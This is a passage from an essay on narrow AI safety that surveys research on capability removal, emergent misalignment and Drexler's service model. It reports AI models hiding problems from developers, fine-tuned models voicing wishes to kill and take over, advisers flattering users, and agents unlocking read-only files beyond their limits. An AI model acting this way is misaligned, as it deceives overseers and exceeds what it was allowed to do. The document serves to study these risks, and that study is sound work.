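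A filter could remove this story but not every trace of the behaviour behind it. Suppose the medical facts show that a drug works better in practice as one pill a day than as four, at the same total dose. A clever enough reader could work out that whoever takes the pills tends to forget them. The results of drug trials also depend on whether patients know which treatment they are getting, which suggests that patients have expectations. An AI for cancer might not need much of this information about behaviour, but an AI for psychiatry could hardly avoid it.

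### Some skills are more dangerous than others

MIRI's more practical idea is to treat everything an AI has to know, and every increase in its ability, as a "safety burden". Some burdens are heavier than others, and MIRI guesses that the heaviest include computer programming, AI research, the psychology of individual people, and game theory, which deals with conflicts between agents. An AI that learns these will become dangerous sooner than one that learns an equal amount about medicine. The designers of a medical AI would therefore estimate the burden of each skill and try to get as much medical ability as possible with the smallest total burden.

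This is a better way to think about narrowness than counting fields. A system that knew all of chemistry, anatomy and genetics would be broad by most people's standards, but it might carry a lighter burden than one that knew only how to write programs and persuade people. This also suggests why general-purpose models are a poor starting point, since learning to predict human writing gives them all the skills that add most to this burden.

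Nobody knows how to measure a burden, though, and MIRI offers only guesses. Another problem is that developers notice the warning signs in current models largely because those models write in ordinary language, sometimes about their own situation. A model that could only express medical facts might have the same tendencies but no way to show them.

MIRI would still rather not try. It thinks most ways of running such a project would kill everyone if the project succeeded in building powerful biomedical AIs. It worries most about the people in charge. When today's developers see a warning sign, it says, they try one fix after another until the sign disappears, usually without learning what caused it. This favours AIs that hide their problems over AIs that don't have them. MIRI says it would trust at most about ten people to run the project.

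It also acknowledges that this is a bad argument to put to a government. If a plan is safe only when the researchers MIRI prefers carry it out, everyone else has to trust MIRI's choice of researchers. It concludes that the sensible policy is to halt frontier AI development. Readers who think MIRI is too pessimistic may not accept that conclusion, but the point about supervision applies to milder plans too, because a rule to stop at the first warning sign works only if the people in charge are willing to stop.

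### The argument against AlphaFold

AlphaFold looks like a counterexample to MIRI's limit, because it is far better than people at predicting protein structures and has shown no sign of having learned that people exist.

AlphaFold's training data does contain information about more than protein shapes. The related sequences from other species record evolution, and AlphaFold depends on that record. The archive of known shapes also reflects the choices of the biologists who filled it, who tended to pick proteins that matter in disease or form good crystals. A very capable program might learn something about biologists from these choices, but that would hardly help it predict the positions of atoms, so training did not push AlphaFold to learn it.

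The task also has a ceiling, because once a prediction is as accurate as a laboratory measurement, further intelligence can't improve the score. MIRI's argument is about an AI that people keep making better at medicine, and medicine has no comparable ceiling.

So traces of the wider world seem to matter mainly when interpreting them would help the AI do its job. Knowing about people would help an AI diagnose the patient who drank the sanitiser, but it would be nearly useless to AlphaFold. Designers could ask whether any proposed system would score better if it understood people, computers or its own situation. If not, MIRI's limit may be too far away to matter.

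AlphaFold is weaker evidence about how larger narrow models would behave. MIRI expects that even an AI with only medical knowledge would develop its own goals if it were large and powerful enough. GPT-3, which MIRI gives as an example of a model too weak to be dangerous, has 175 billion parameters, nearly 1,900 times as many as AlphaFold 2. Nobody has trained a protein model large enough to test MIRI's prediction.

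The two cases are fairly compatible. AlphaFold shows that some superhuman biology doesn't require general intelligence, while MIRI's argument suggests that a single AI for all of medicine eventually would. How far narrow AI can go in medicine depends a lot on how much of the work people can divide into tasks like AlphaFold's, with fixed inputs, plenty of data and a clear score. People would then have to combine the pieces or find other systems to do it.

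### What a diagnosis leaves undecided

Even a perfectly confined medical AI would work in a field full of value questions. Some already arise in MAI-DxO. Dr. Stewardship vetoes expensive tests that would reveal little, and someone has to decide how much a test must reveal to be worth ordering. Nori and colleagues use money as a rough measure of a test's whole burden on the patient, and acknowledge that a system for real hospitals would also have to consider pain, risk and waiting.

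None of the 304 patients in the study was healthy, so it couldn't measure how often the system finds a disease that isn't there. Suppose that 10 people in 1,000 have a serious disease, and that a system finds all 10 but also wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 990. That makes about 50 false alarms, so five out of every six people it flags don't have the disease. Whether that is acceptable depends on how unpleasant the next test is and how bad it would be to miss a case. A more accurate system would raise fewer false alarms, but people would still have to decide how many to accept.

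Patients may also not want to know their diagnosis. A genetic test can tell someone whether they will develop Huntington's disease, which is fatal and has no cure, and most people at risk choose not to take it. An AI that scores a point for each correct diagnosis would order the test. Even the question about hand sanitiser led to a confession that the patient may not have wanted in a permanent record.

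Near the end of life, people may disagree about the aim of treatment. A treatment that adds six weeks, most of them in hospital, is a success if the aim is survival. One patient will want those weeks, perhaps to see a grandchild born, while another with the same illness will want to go home. An AI can't determine which a patient wants from medical knowledge alone, but it can ask.

Other questions concern more than one patient. Suppose two people need the same donated liver. Anna will die this week without it and would gain five years with it. Ben would gain twenty years and can wait a few months, but he may not be offered another liver. An AI might estimate these figures better than any surgeon, but the estimates wouldn't settle whether the liver should go to the sicker patient or to the one who would gain more.

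An ordinary specification can also contain a choice like this that is easy to miss. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* on a program that American hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient would cost, as a stand-in for how ill they were. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program rated Black patients as healthier than they were. The program was narrow and stayed within its task, but its designers had made a value judgement when they chose what it should predict, perhaps without noticing.

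Suleyman notes that life expectancy has already more than doubled in the past 250 years. If AI cured most diseases of ageing, as MIRI thinks a medical AI conceivably could, people would have to rethink pensions, careers and inheritance, and some rulers would stay in power much longer. Curing ageing would therefore have one of the largest value footprints of any task, though few people would refuse a cure for that reason.

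Medicine has an advantage over most fields here. Doctors have argued about these questions for a long time, and they have consent forms, ethics committees and published rules for allocating organs. These don't resolve every disagreement, but they give a cautious AI somewhere to send a question. Contrary to the paralysis objection, an AI that asks doesn't hand all the work back. If it finds the disease and leaves the choice of treatment to the patient and the doctor, it has still made a diagnosis that four out of five generalists missed.

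This argument favours AI systems that predict over ones that decide. AlphaFold's predicted protein structures and forecasts of a hurricane's path are useful to people with very different values, who remain free to choose how to act on them. An AI told to make a population healthier would have to make most of the value judgments itself.

### Tools that work in both directions

The greatest weakness of narrow systems in biology may be that people with bad intentions can use their predictions too. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. Biological design tools work in the opposite direction. A scientist describes what a protein should do, and the program proposes sequences that might do it. Such proteins could become medicines or vaccines, or break down pollutants, but in principle the same kind of tool could help someone design something harmful. A program that helps chemists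 avoid poisonous molecules by predicting which ones are toxic could also help someone looking for a poison.

Narrow capability doesn't protect against misuse. A tool with no goals won't turn against its makers, but it will also carry out a customer's harmful requests. A general-purpose model can at least detect suspicious requests, because it has some knowledge of people and their motives. MIRI would keep that kind of knowledge out of a medical AI.

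MIRI's guesses about which subjects are dangerous include programming and game theory but not biology, because they concern an AI that develops goals of its own. Someone worried about people misusing the AI would rank parts of biology near the top.

As with cryptography, much depends on who gets the result first and how fast everyone else can respond. Even with AI's help, developing a vaccine and giving it to billions of people takes far longer than fixing a bug in a software library.

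Turning a harmful design into a physical substance takes materials, equipment and skill, which gives people a chance to step in. Companies that make DNA to order can check what their customers ask for, although they have to keep up with designs nobody has seen before. Developers can limit who uses the most capable tools, and they can leave dangerous material out of the training data or try to remove the knowledge later.

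DeepMind made its predicted protein shapes free for anyone to use. That was probably right for a catalogue of mostly natural proteins, since it helped many researchers and gave little to anyone planning harm. The same policy would be much riskier for a tool that can design new proteins.

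## Making a narrow model out of a general one

A company that wants an AI for medicine alone could train one on medicine from the start, or take a general-purpose model and remove its other abilities. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tried both methods on small neural networks, and later tried cutting down a language model. They observe that the best models at mathematics and coding can also answer questions about Roman history and home cooking. This breadth may just be convenient, because one general model can serve many customers, or a model may have to learn broadly to become that good at mathematics.

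### Learning the parts before the whole

The main experiment uses puzzles about odd and even numbers. For example, a network might receive the eight digits 1 0 0 1 1 0 1 1.

- Puzzle A asks whether the number of 1s in positions 1 and 4 is odd. Both digits are 1, which makes two, so the answer is no.
- Puzzle B asks the same about positions 2 and 7. They hold a 0 and a 1, so the answer is yes.
- The combined puzzle asks about all four positions. They hold three 1s, so the answer is yes.

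A few extra digits specify which puzzle to solve, but the network has to learn from examples with answers which positions count. Once it can solve A and B, the combined puzzle is easy, because the total is odd whenever exactly one of the two counts is odd. A network trained only on the combined puzzle has to find all four positions at once.

Michaud and colleagues used 64 digits and four simple puzzles of four positions each, so their combined puzzle depends on 16 positions. There are about 635,000 ways to choose 4 positions out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. Near misses don't help, because an answer based on 15 of the 16 positions is right only half the time, no better than guessing.

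The researchers trained 40 networks, each from a different random start, on the simple puzzles and the combined one together. Of these, 27 learned the combined puzzle within two billion examples, typically after no more than 200 million. When they trained 40 networks on the combined puzzle alone, none learned it within two billion examples.

Broader training probably helps because a network solves the simple puzzles in its first layer and combines the answers in its second. As this explanation predicts, networks with only one such layer learned much more slowly, and just 19 of 40 succeeded. But 19 is still far more than none, so some of the benefit must come from somewhere else.

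The "broad" training in the experiment covered only the four parts of one puzzle, so the result is less of a problem for training a narrow AI from scratch than it seems. By analogy, a medical AI might need to learn arithmetic and chemistry before it could learn to diagnose, but the experiment gives no reason to teach it unrelated subjects such as history.

Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived and don't know whether real tasks have similarly strong effects. They point out that self-driving cars, unlike language models, don't need to train on a broad collection of text. AlphaFold likewise learned to predict protein shapes without training on text.

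Building a narrow medical AI is difficult because nobody has a list of the simple skills that medicine depends on. Few people would have thought to teach it where hospitals keep their hand sanitiser, for example. A developer who doesn't know which skills are necessary can include everything, but the result is a general-purpose model.

### Cutting a skill out

The other route starts with a network that already has the skill. If each skill had its own neurons, the small units that make up a network, a developer could keep the neurons for medicine and delete, or "prune", the rest. Michaud and colleagues tested pruning on networks that had learned two families of puzzles, each with three simple puzzles and a fourth that combined them. They wanted to keep the skill of solving the first combined puzzle and remove the skill of solving the second.

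1. They switched off one neuron at a time and measured how much this changed the network's performance on the wanted puzzle.
2. They deleted neurons, starting with those that had made the least difference.
3. They trained the remaining network on the wanted puzzle for another 1,000 steps to repair the damage. This was too little training to learn the puzzle from nothing, so any recovery meant that part of the old solution had survived.
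4. They checked whether a little training could bring back the unwanted puzzle too.

Some of the unwanted skill could often be recovered, even after researchers had deleted as many neurons as they could without ruining the network's performance on the wanted puzzle. In other networks, the two skills could be separated cleanly. Which of these happened depended heavily on the network's random initial weights.

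If one neuron can help with both puzzles, ordinary training does nothing to make the network use two. Some researchers also think networks have to represent more features than they have neurons, so features must share neurons.

Michaud and colleagues then gave the network a reason to be tidy. They trained it further on the wanted puzzle, with a penalty on the size of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts:

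quantity to minimise = error on the wanted puzzle + λ × Σ (size of each neuron's weights)

The size of a neuron's weights is the square root of the sum of their squares, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If a neuron contributes little to solving the puzzle, the penalty outweighs its contribution, so training shrinks all of its weights towards zero together. After 10,000 steps, the researchers could delete more neurons than before without losing the model's ability to solve the wanted puzzle, and they could not restore its ability to solve the unwanted one, however few neurons they deleted.

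Pruning can narrow a small network that has learned a toy task, but the results for language models are less clear. The researchers took Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, and tried to turn it into a smaller model for the programming language Python by deleting neurons and then retraining it on Python code. This took much less data than training a small model from scratch or training one to imitate a larger model. Using the sparsity penalty was less efficient here than pruning without it and repairing the damage by retraining.

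But after moderate retraining, a model with neurons deleted at random did about as well as one that had lost the neurons that seemed least useful for Python. If Llama had a distinct set of Python neurons, random deletion should have removed many of them and produced a worse model.

The researchers acknowledge that their method of choosing neurons was simple and that a better one might separate skills more cleanly. They also tested the pruned model only on Python. It was smaller, but it may not have been any narrower, since it may still have been able to write sonnets or phishing emails.

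### Leaving a subject out

Other researchers have had more success with the reverse problem of building a general model that lacks knowledge of one subject. Most of them want to prevent misuse, for example by offering the public a model with knowledge of biology but not of how to make a biological weapon.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Deleting every medical document from the training data would miss the medical knowledge in documents about other subjects. For example, an article about growing vegetables in water may mention salmonella once. Deleting the article also removes what it says about vegetables, but keeping it teaches the model a little medicine.

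Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads. They trained a small model to judge from context whether each token was medical, since "virus" can mean a pathogen or a malicious program. They then tried two ways of filtering. The first left the medical tokens in the new model's training text but did not train the model to predict them. The second replaced each medical token with a blank marker.

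They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. With the second version, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Deleting whole documents had a much smaller effect, leaving the model about as good as an unfiltered one trained with one-thirtieth of the computing. The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, and one of the models described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

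Filtering worked better on larger models, which is encouraging because the models people worry about are much larger than the ones tested. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, since a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses.

They also found that a filtered model could still learn to decline medical questions, and did so more reliably than an unfiltered one. Apparently a model can easily recognise a subject it wasn't trained on. It was worse at telling one such subject from another, such as neurology from infectious disease. These results partly answer the worry that a narrow tool can't detect a suspicious request, because a model may be able to identify a question about poisons as outside its training without understanding poisons.

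### A part that comes out

A filter can only keep out what somebody has labelled. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, instead let the model learn the unwanted subject, but in a place from which they could remove it. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and reserved a small part of each layer for biology. Their method, selective gradient masking, treats three kinds of text differently:

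1. When the model reads an article labelled as biology, training changes only the reserved part.
2. When it reads text that is clearly about something else, the reserved part is switched off, so the rest of the model learns to manage without it.
3. When nobody is sure what the text is about, training changes the whole model as usual.

At the end, the researchers set every number in the reserved part to zero. For any given level of general knowledge, this removed more biology than filtering out the biology articles did. It also removed more than a stricter filter that left out articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment too.

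Surprisingly little knowledge from the third kind of text leaked into the rest of the model. The researchers measured this with smaller models trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. In one run, 144 million tokens of Spanish had no label. After the researchers removed the reserved part, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens. The reserved part already handled Spanish, so the unlabelled Spanish mostly changed that part too.

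*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended this idea to several subjects at once. Its models have up to 5 billion parameters, divided between a large core and small removable modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. A company could give a vaccine laboratory the version with virology and everyone else the version without it. One training run produces every combination, and the results closely matched what separate runs on filtered data would have achieved with five times the computing.

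All these methods require training a new model. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) started with models that were already trained, including Qwen3.5, which has 35 billion parameters. Each layer of this model contains 256 small networks called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token. The researchers added eight new experts to every layer, copied from those the router picked more often for text on dangerous biology than for ordinary text. Further training on dangerous text then changed only the new experts and the router, while the model processed ordinary text without the new experts. Finally, the researchers removed the new experts.

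The model's score on a multiple-choice test of dangerous biological knowledge fell from 83.2 to 32.4 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Removing the experts alone lowered the score to 62.9 percent. A second step, which scrambled the model's remaining responses to the subject, lowered it to 32.4 percent.

Even so, it mattered which experts the researchers removed. In another model, removing the new experts lowered the score from 79.4 to 64.3 percent, while removing the same number of original experts at random barely changed it. The opposite had happened with Llama and Python, perhaps because nobody had trained Llama to keep its Python ability in one place.

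### Teaching it again

Anyone who can download a model can also train it further, so removing a subject isn't much use if that training quickly restores it. Removal is usually compared with unlearning, which changes a finished model so that it stops giving the unwanted answers. RMU, a well-known unlearning method, does this by scrambling the model's internal representation of the subject.

| Method | Subject removed | After retraining | Cost |
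|---|---|---|---|
| Token filtering (Rathi and Radford) | Medicine | Takes 13 times as much text to restore as after RMU | Slightly worse at biology |
| Gradient masking (Shilov and colleagues) | Biology | Takes 350 steps to restore, against 50 after RMU | 5 to 6 percent more computing for the same general ability |
| Removable experts (Jin and colleagues) | Dangerous biology | Test score rises from 32.4 to 42.8 percent, against 44.1 to 78.3 after RMU | General knowledge score falls from 82.4 to 77.2 percent |

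Unlearning does so badly because it changes what a model says now but not how easily it learns. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, using facts about invented writers that a small model had never seen. They applied several unlearning methods to block the subject in advance, but further training still taught the model a good deal about the writers. After RMU, for example, further training raised the model's score from 0.032 to 0.257 on a scale where 1 means people can extract the answers in full.

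The figures for removable experts come from tests in which Jin and colleagues put the experts back before the retraining and took them out again afterwards, so that the experts would absorb anything dangerous. The company that owns the model can do this, but someone who downloads the public version can't, because it doesn't include those experts. When the researchers retrained the cut-down model without putting the experts back, its score rose to 63.0 percent. They had left the life sciences out of the retraining text, so this tested an ordinary user's retraining, not an attempt to restore the subject. The method did less well on another model, Intern-S2, whose score rose from 29.6 to 55.0 percent even with the experts in place during the retraining.

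With the new experts taken out, Qwen3.5 also scored about 5 points lower on general knowledge than the original model. Jin and colleagues report a change of less than 3 points, but they were comparing the model with and without the new experts. Most of the loss was in biology and health, which is acceptable for a public chatbot but much less so for a hospital.

None of these methods stops someone from giving a biology textbook to a model that lacks biology knowledge, and the model can still read the book and reason about it. Shilov and colleagues expect that a user could supply the missing knowledge in a prompt, as other researchers have found with filtered models.

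### Deleting one subject and keeping one

The narrow-task reply requires a model with knowledge of one subject and little else. Removing one subject from a general-purpose model produces almost the opposite. Without virology, the model would be less useful to someone planning an epidemic, but it could still write programs, send emails and plan a holiday, so it would be no easier to confine to duplicating a strawberry.

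Developers also can't simply reverse these methods to keep one subject and remove the rest. Biology made up 3.7 percent of the Wikipedia text that Shilov and colleagues used. If they had kept only the biology, the model would have had to learn both English and biology from about 137 million tokens instead of 3.7 billion. Roland and colleagues tested an older design that gives each subject its own module, with no shared core. It did badly when some subjects had much less text than others, because each module had to learn the basics of language from its own text. Every version of their own model keeps the core, which contains most of what people would call general ability.

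If a filter meant to remove virology misses a few sentences, the model learns a little virology. But a filter meant to keep only medicine has to catch every trace of every other subject, which is why MIRI suggested first translating the medical facts into a special language.

MIRI's idea of a safety burden suggests that a few subjects, such as programming and the psychology of individual people, account for much of the danger. A useful middle course may be for a developer to delete those and keep safer ones, such as cooking. The number of subjects doesn't seem to be an obstacle in small models. When Roland and colleagues went from 4 removable topics to 20 in a model trained on children's stories, the separation became only slightly worse.

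The obstacle is more likely to be the kind of subject being filtered out. A classifier can find virology by its vocabulary, but understanding what someone wants, or planning several steps ahead, has no distinctive vocabulary and appears in detective novels, recipes and court reports. Rathi and Radford call their method a "blunt instrument" because it removes text about a subject, which is not quite the same as the text that teaches a skill. Roland and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to cleanly separate a wanted ability from an unwanted one when the two overlap too much.

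### Narrow lessons, broad effects

Nobody has yet made a strong language model with only narrow abilities, so most companies direct a general-purpose model toward one job instead. They fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of that job. Microsoft similarly plans to tune its models for particular industries. One would naturally expect a narrow set of examples to have narrow effects.

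In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that this isn't always so. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. It expressed a willingness to kill people and a desire to take over the world, although its training examples contained nothing of the kind. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

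Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They gave each model sentences to finish, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A model trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship. After training on insecure code, the same model described tracking the person down with a gun.

GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only 2 of the 12 open models did so consistently. Both had more than 200 billion parameters, and the effect was generally stronger in larger models. This is worrying for the narrow-task reply, which is about very capable models.

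Schreiber and Goldstein also found a fairly simple remedy, which was to stop training after the models had learned most of the job but before they became misaligned. On average, a model had learned 93 percent of the skill by the last point at which it still behaved normally. That may be good enough for many jobs, although a company under pressure to improve its product will be tempted to keep training for the other 7 percent. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several training schedules and did not find a strong run that learned the narrow job equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

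The bad behaviour doesn't spread evenly. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how similar each question was to the training examples, using the model's representations of both from before the fine-tuning. The more similar the question, the worse the answer tended to be after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance from the training examples and bad behaviour. Bad examples written as computer code also caused, on average, about half as much misalignment as examples with the same content written as advice.

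If this is right, a developer could predict where a fine-tuned model is likely to misbehave and test it there first. A model trained to give medical advice would be most likely to misbehave in other conversations where people ask for advice, which are very common.

Other researchers are less sure that the effect is stable. *An Emergent Mirage*, a July 2026 study, found that a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. With the lengths matched, the researchers could repeatedly make the same model misaligned and then well behaved again. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that results shift substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. It also lists several competing explanations for the effect: fine-tuning may strengthen a villainous character that the model already knew how to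 play, the model may infer a bad intention from the examples, or the cause may lie in the training process itself.

All these experiments used examples that were bad in some way, and training on secure code did far less harm. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on good medical advice therefore has no particular reason to expect threats of violence from it, but the hospital may not know whether its examples are good. The American program that underestimated how sick Black patients were had been trained on ordinary hospital records, and nobody had meant to teach it anything wrong.

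Li, Dai and colleagues also mention an argument by Soligo and colleagues that it is easier to make a model misbehave in general than to make it misbehave on only one task. If the same is true of good behaviour, it may be harder to train a model to have a narrow aim than a broad one. A model that learns to stop after one strawberry might learn this as part of some broader habit, and its makers would have to find out which habit.

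### Many circuits or one method?

Michaud and colleagues end their paper by asking what makes general-purpose models so capable. A model may contain a very large number of separate circuits, each of which does one particular thing. It would then seem general because it has so many of them. Alternatively, most of its ability may come from a single method that it applies to whatever it is given.

Using filtering or removable parts, researchers can take medicine or biology out of a model and leave its knowledge of other subjects almost intact. This is consistent with separate circuits, but also with a single method of reasoning, because what they removed was mostly knowledge. A model that lacked medical knowledge would fail at some medical problems even if its general method of reasoning were intact.

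Pruning gives more direct evidence, but the results are hard to interpret. Random deletion worked as well as targeted deletion in Llama, so the model's skill at Python can't be confined to a few neurons of its own. It may still use different machinery from other skills, because separate mechanisms can be spread across the same neurons and remain separable.

Fu, Duan and Cai describe abilities in roughly this way in *SCALPEL* (2026). They worked with the same small Llama model and looked for a simple pattern of changes, spread thinly over many layers, that would remove one ability. To remove translation, for example, they trained the changes until the model gave "adios" and "bonjour" equal probability as the French for "hello", while penalising any effect on ordinary text. They report removing abilities such as translation and analogical reasoning while preserving others. If so, an ability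 can be removed separately even if it isn't located in one part of the model. However, the changes work by making the model rate wrong answers as likely as right ones, and as with unlearning, a little training might bring the ability back.

The puzzle experiment suggests that the two possibilities may also be mixed. The combined puzzle had its own solution, but the network built it from the solutions to simpler puzzles. Similarly, a model may have thousands of circuits specific to medicine that all depend on a few shared circuits for language, arithmetic and working out what causes what.

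If a model is mostly separate circuits, developers should in principle be able to copy the circuits for medicine, and whatever those depend on, into a smaller model that is just as good at medicine but can't do much else. If it is mostly one method, a model that is good enough at medicine will contain the same method as a general-purpose model. It would lack only facts about other subjects, many of which it could look up.

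## Splitting a large goal among many limited services

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that enough limited AI systems, which he calls services, could do anything people want from a superintelligence, although none of them would pursue a large goal. A hospital gets good results from people who each know one part of medicine, so perhaps nobody needs a single AI that is good at all of it.

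### How a service works

One of Drexler's main examples is translation. A program receives a text, returns it in another language and stops. A larger project would work roughly like this:

1. A person asks for something. Some services ask what the person means and suggest ways of doing it.
2. Development services find or build a system for each task, and test it before anyone uses it.
3. Each system gets fixed inputs, a budget of time and computing, and a description of the output. It delivers the output and stops.
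4. Other services look for faults in the result or propose rivals to it.
5. People compare the options and choose one.
6. Developers collect records from every copy in use, train a better version, test it and release it.

The second step can apply to AI research too. One service might propose training methods while others design chips or write tests, and together they could improve AI very quickly. No service would have to rewrite itself, because the system that builds a translator is separate from the translator. But Drexler accepts that services able to build almost anything could also build a dangerous agent for someone who wanted one.

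Drexler's services have narrow aims but not necessarily narrow capabilities. He thinks a translator would do better if it understood psychology, history and engineering, and that this knowledge would be safe as long as the translator used it only to translate. Limits on the services' time, computing and information also restrict what they can do.

The strawberry AI had a reason to build a fortress because it maximized only the probability of success. Drexler expects developers to score a service on efficiency as well as quality, so wasted effort would lower its score. This discourages waste only if the score includes every cost. A service charged only for its own computing could save money by using someone else's computers.

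Advice is harder to limit, because an adviser scored on results has a reason to make people follow the advice. Suppose a plan is worth 10 if people follow it and nothing if they don't. An honest description persuades them half the time, and a flattering one persuades them 90 percent of the time. The honest adviser scores 5 on average and the flatterer 9. Drexler would instead score advisers on how well the plan would turn out if people followed it. Both then score 10, so flattery doesn't raise the score. But this scoring doesn't penalize flattery either, and Drexler worries that competition for customers will favour advisers that tell people what they want to hear.

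### Designing a vaccine

Soares once warned that an AI told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replies that developers are unlikely to treat biomedical research as a single task. It consists of very different jobs, and many of the decisions already belong to funders, regulators, doctors and patients. The work of designing a vaccine might divide like this:

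| Task | What the service returns | Value judgement | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a disease | Likely deaths, costs and chances of success | Whose illness comes first | Governments and funders |
| Predict the shapes of the virus's proteins | Coordinates for each atom | Almost none | Nobody |
| Propose vaccines | A ranked list of designs | Whom the vaccine should protect best, and who may see the designs | Research directors and a biosafety committee |
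| Plan a trial | Several possible trials | What risks volunteers may take | An ethics committee and the volunteers |
| Analyse the trial | Estimates of benefits and harms | Little, if someone has already set the criteria | The regulator, beforehand |
| Approve a vaccine | A comparison of the candidates | How many serious reactions are acceptable | The regulator |
| Distribute the first doses | Several delivery schedules | Who goes first | The health ministry |

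Better predictions don't remove the need for judgement in the approval decision. Suppose 100 people in a million would become severely ill without a vaccine. Vaccine A prevents 90 of these cases but causes 10 equally severe reactions. Vaccine B prevents 80 and causes 1. If all severe illness counts the same, A is slightly better, with a net benefit of 80 cases to B's 79. If a harm the vaccine causes counts twice as much as one it fails to prevent, B is better, by 78 to 70. A service could estimate all these figures and still be unable to choose between A and B.

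Other judgements are easier to miss because they fall between two tasks. If the design service ranks vaccines by how well they work in healthy young adults, perhaps because most of the data comes from them, the later services may never receive the vaccine that would work best in old people. The American hospital program that used cost as a stand-in for illness failed in a similar way.

Still, the table contains only a few large decisions, which should ease the worry about paralysis. Drexler also partly answers the objection that an AI that keeps asking questions hands the work back to people. If 1,000 copies of a service each raise the same 50 questions, people face 50,000 interruptions. If developers collect the answers and update every copy, people may have to answer only 50. This works better for questions of fact than for questions of value, which another hospital may want answered differently.

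### Why tools tend to become agents

When a service only gives advice, somebody has to act on it, so a system that acts by itself will usually be faster. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argued in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that this advantage would push people to turn their tools into agents. For example, an agent could buy a share in the time it takes a trader to read a tool's recommendation to buy it.

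Branwen also expected agents to think and learn better than tools. An AI that can act can choose which data to study, decide how long to spend on a problem, run an experiment or look something up, while a tool is limited to what its users give it.

Drexler accepts the point about speed for quick decisions, such as trades or missile defence. He expects people to keep the slower and more important decisions, because an AI that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options. He observes that a company with many self-driving cars can pool their experience and train one system on all of it, so the system learns far more than any single car could. His model also allows agents if each has a bounded task, but he thinks nobody needs an agent that rewrites itself and pursues open-ended goals.

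Branwen was right about the products people would want. The coding systems of 2026 are used because they edit files and run commands themselves. Drexler was right that most of these agents would get bounded jobs. The tests by Qu and colleagues also give him some support, because the program that stopped to ask completed the largest share of its jobs.

But a bounded job doesn't guarantee bounded behaviour. Drexler's argument is strongest for a system whose only aim is to finish its job within its budget. The agents that unlocked read-only files also had bounded jobs, but they overstepped because the lock was in the way.

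*Agenty AGI How Tempting* (2022), a blog post, mostly agrees with the view that intelligence is the hard part and adding agency is more like writing a prompt. If so, people can get the intelligence without building a risky agent. Unfortunately, anyone with a good enough service can then easily turn it into an agent.

Drexler later described his design as an "open agency", in which some AIs propose plans, others criticise them, and others carry out bounded parts of the plans people choose. In his example of planning a trip, the bounded task is to make the reservations. A commenter on *The Open Agency Model* objected that developers can give a single agent a time limit and a budget too. The commenter also wanted people to examine an AI's internal activity while it writes a plan, since a written plan may be deceptive whichever design produced it. Both points seem right. The main advantage of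 dividing the work is that people see the plan before anyone acts on it, but this doesn't help much if they can't understand it.

### What Drexler thinks now

In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler (2025) admits that in 2019 he had no idea how strong and general language models would become, but says that "the broader picture remains intact". He now expects large general models to direct many smaller, specialised ones, which makes generality one more specialty, like the main contractor's job on a building site.

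Part of his argument is about cost. The computing needed to train a model grows roughly with its number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data. Developers usually increase the two together, so the cost grows with the square of the model's size:

training cost ∝ parameters × data ∝ parameters²

A model one tenth the size therefore costs about one hundredth as much to train. A developer could train 100 models with 50 billion parameters each for the price of one with 500 billion. Together, the smaller models would have 5 trillion parameters, ten times as many as the large one.

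However, much of the extra capacity would be duplicated, since each of the 100 models would have to learn language and basic facts. Someone also has to decide where to specialise, gather the data and check the results. Drexler notes that fine-tuning an existing model avoids some of this work, and he expects AI to help doctors and engineers with the rest.

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (short for "comprehensive AI services") argues that the 2019 report missed how much cheaper it is to start from a general model. Suppose automating each task from scratch costs $1 trillion, while building a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion. The two methods cost the same for one task, but for 1,000 tasks the first costs $1,000 trillion and the second about $2 trillion.

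Companies would still have a reason to specialise, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. But most services would descend from a few general models, and a flaw in one of those could spread to thousands of services. According to the post, this risk is partly offset because only a few companies could afford to build the general models, which would make them easier to control.

Drexler keeps the basic design in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an essay from around the start of 2026. AIs compete to propose plans, people choose with advice from other AIs, and specialised systems carry out bounded tasks. He compares this to a space programme, in which no single person understands everything but the spacecraft still reaches the Moon. So his position on who sets the goals has hardly changed, but he now includes some very general models among the system's parts.

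### Folding proteins and folding laundry

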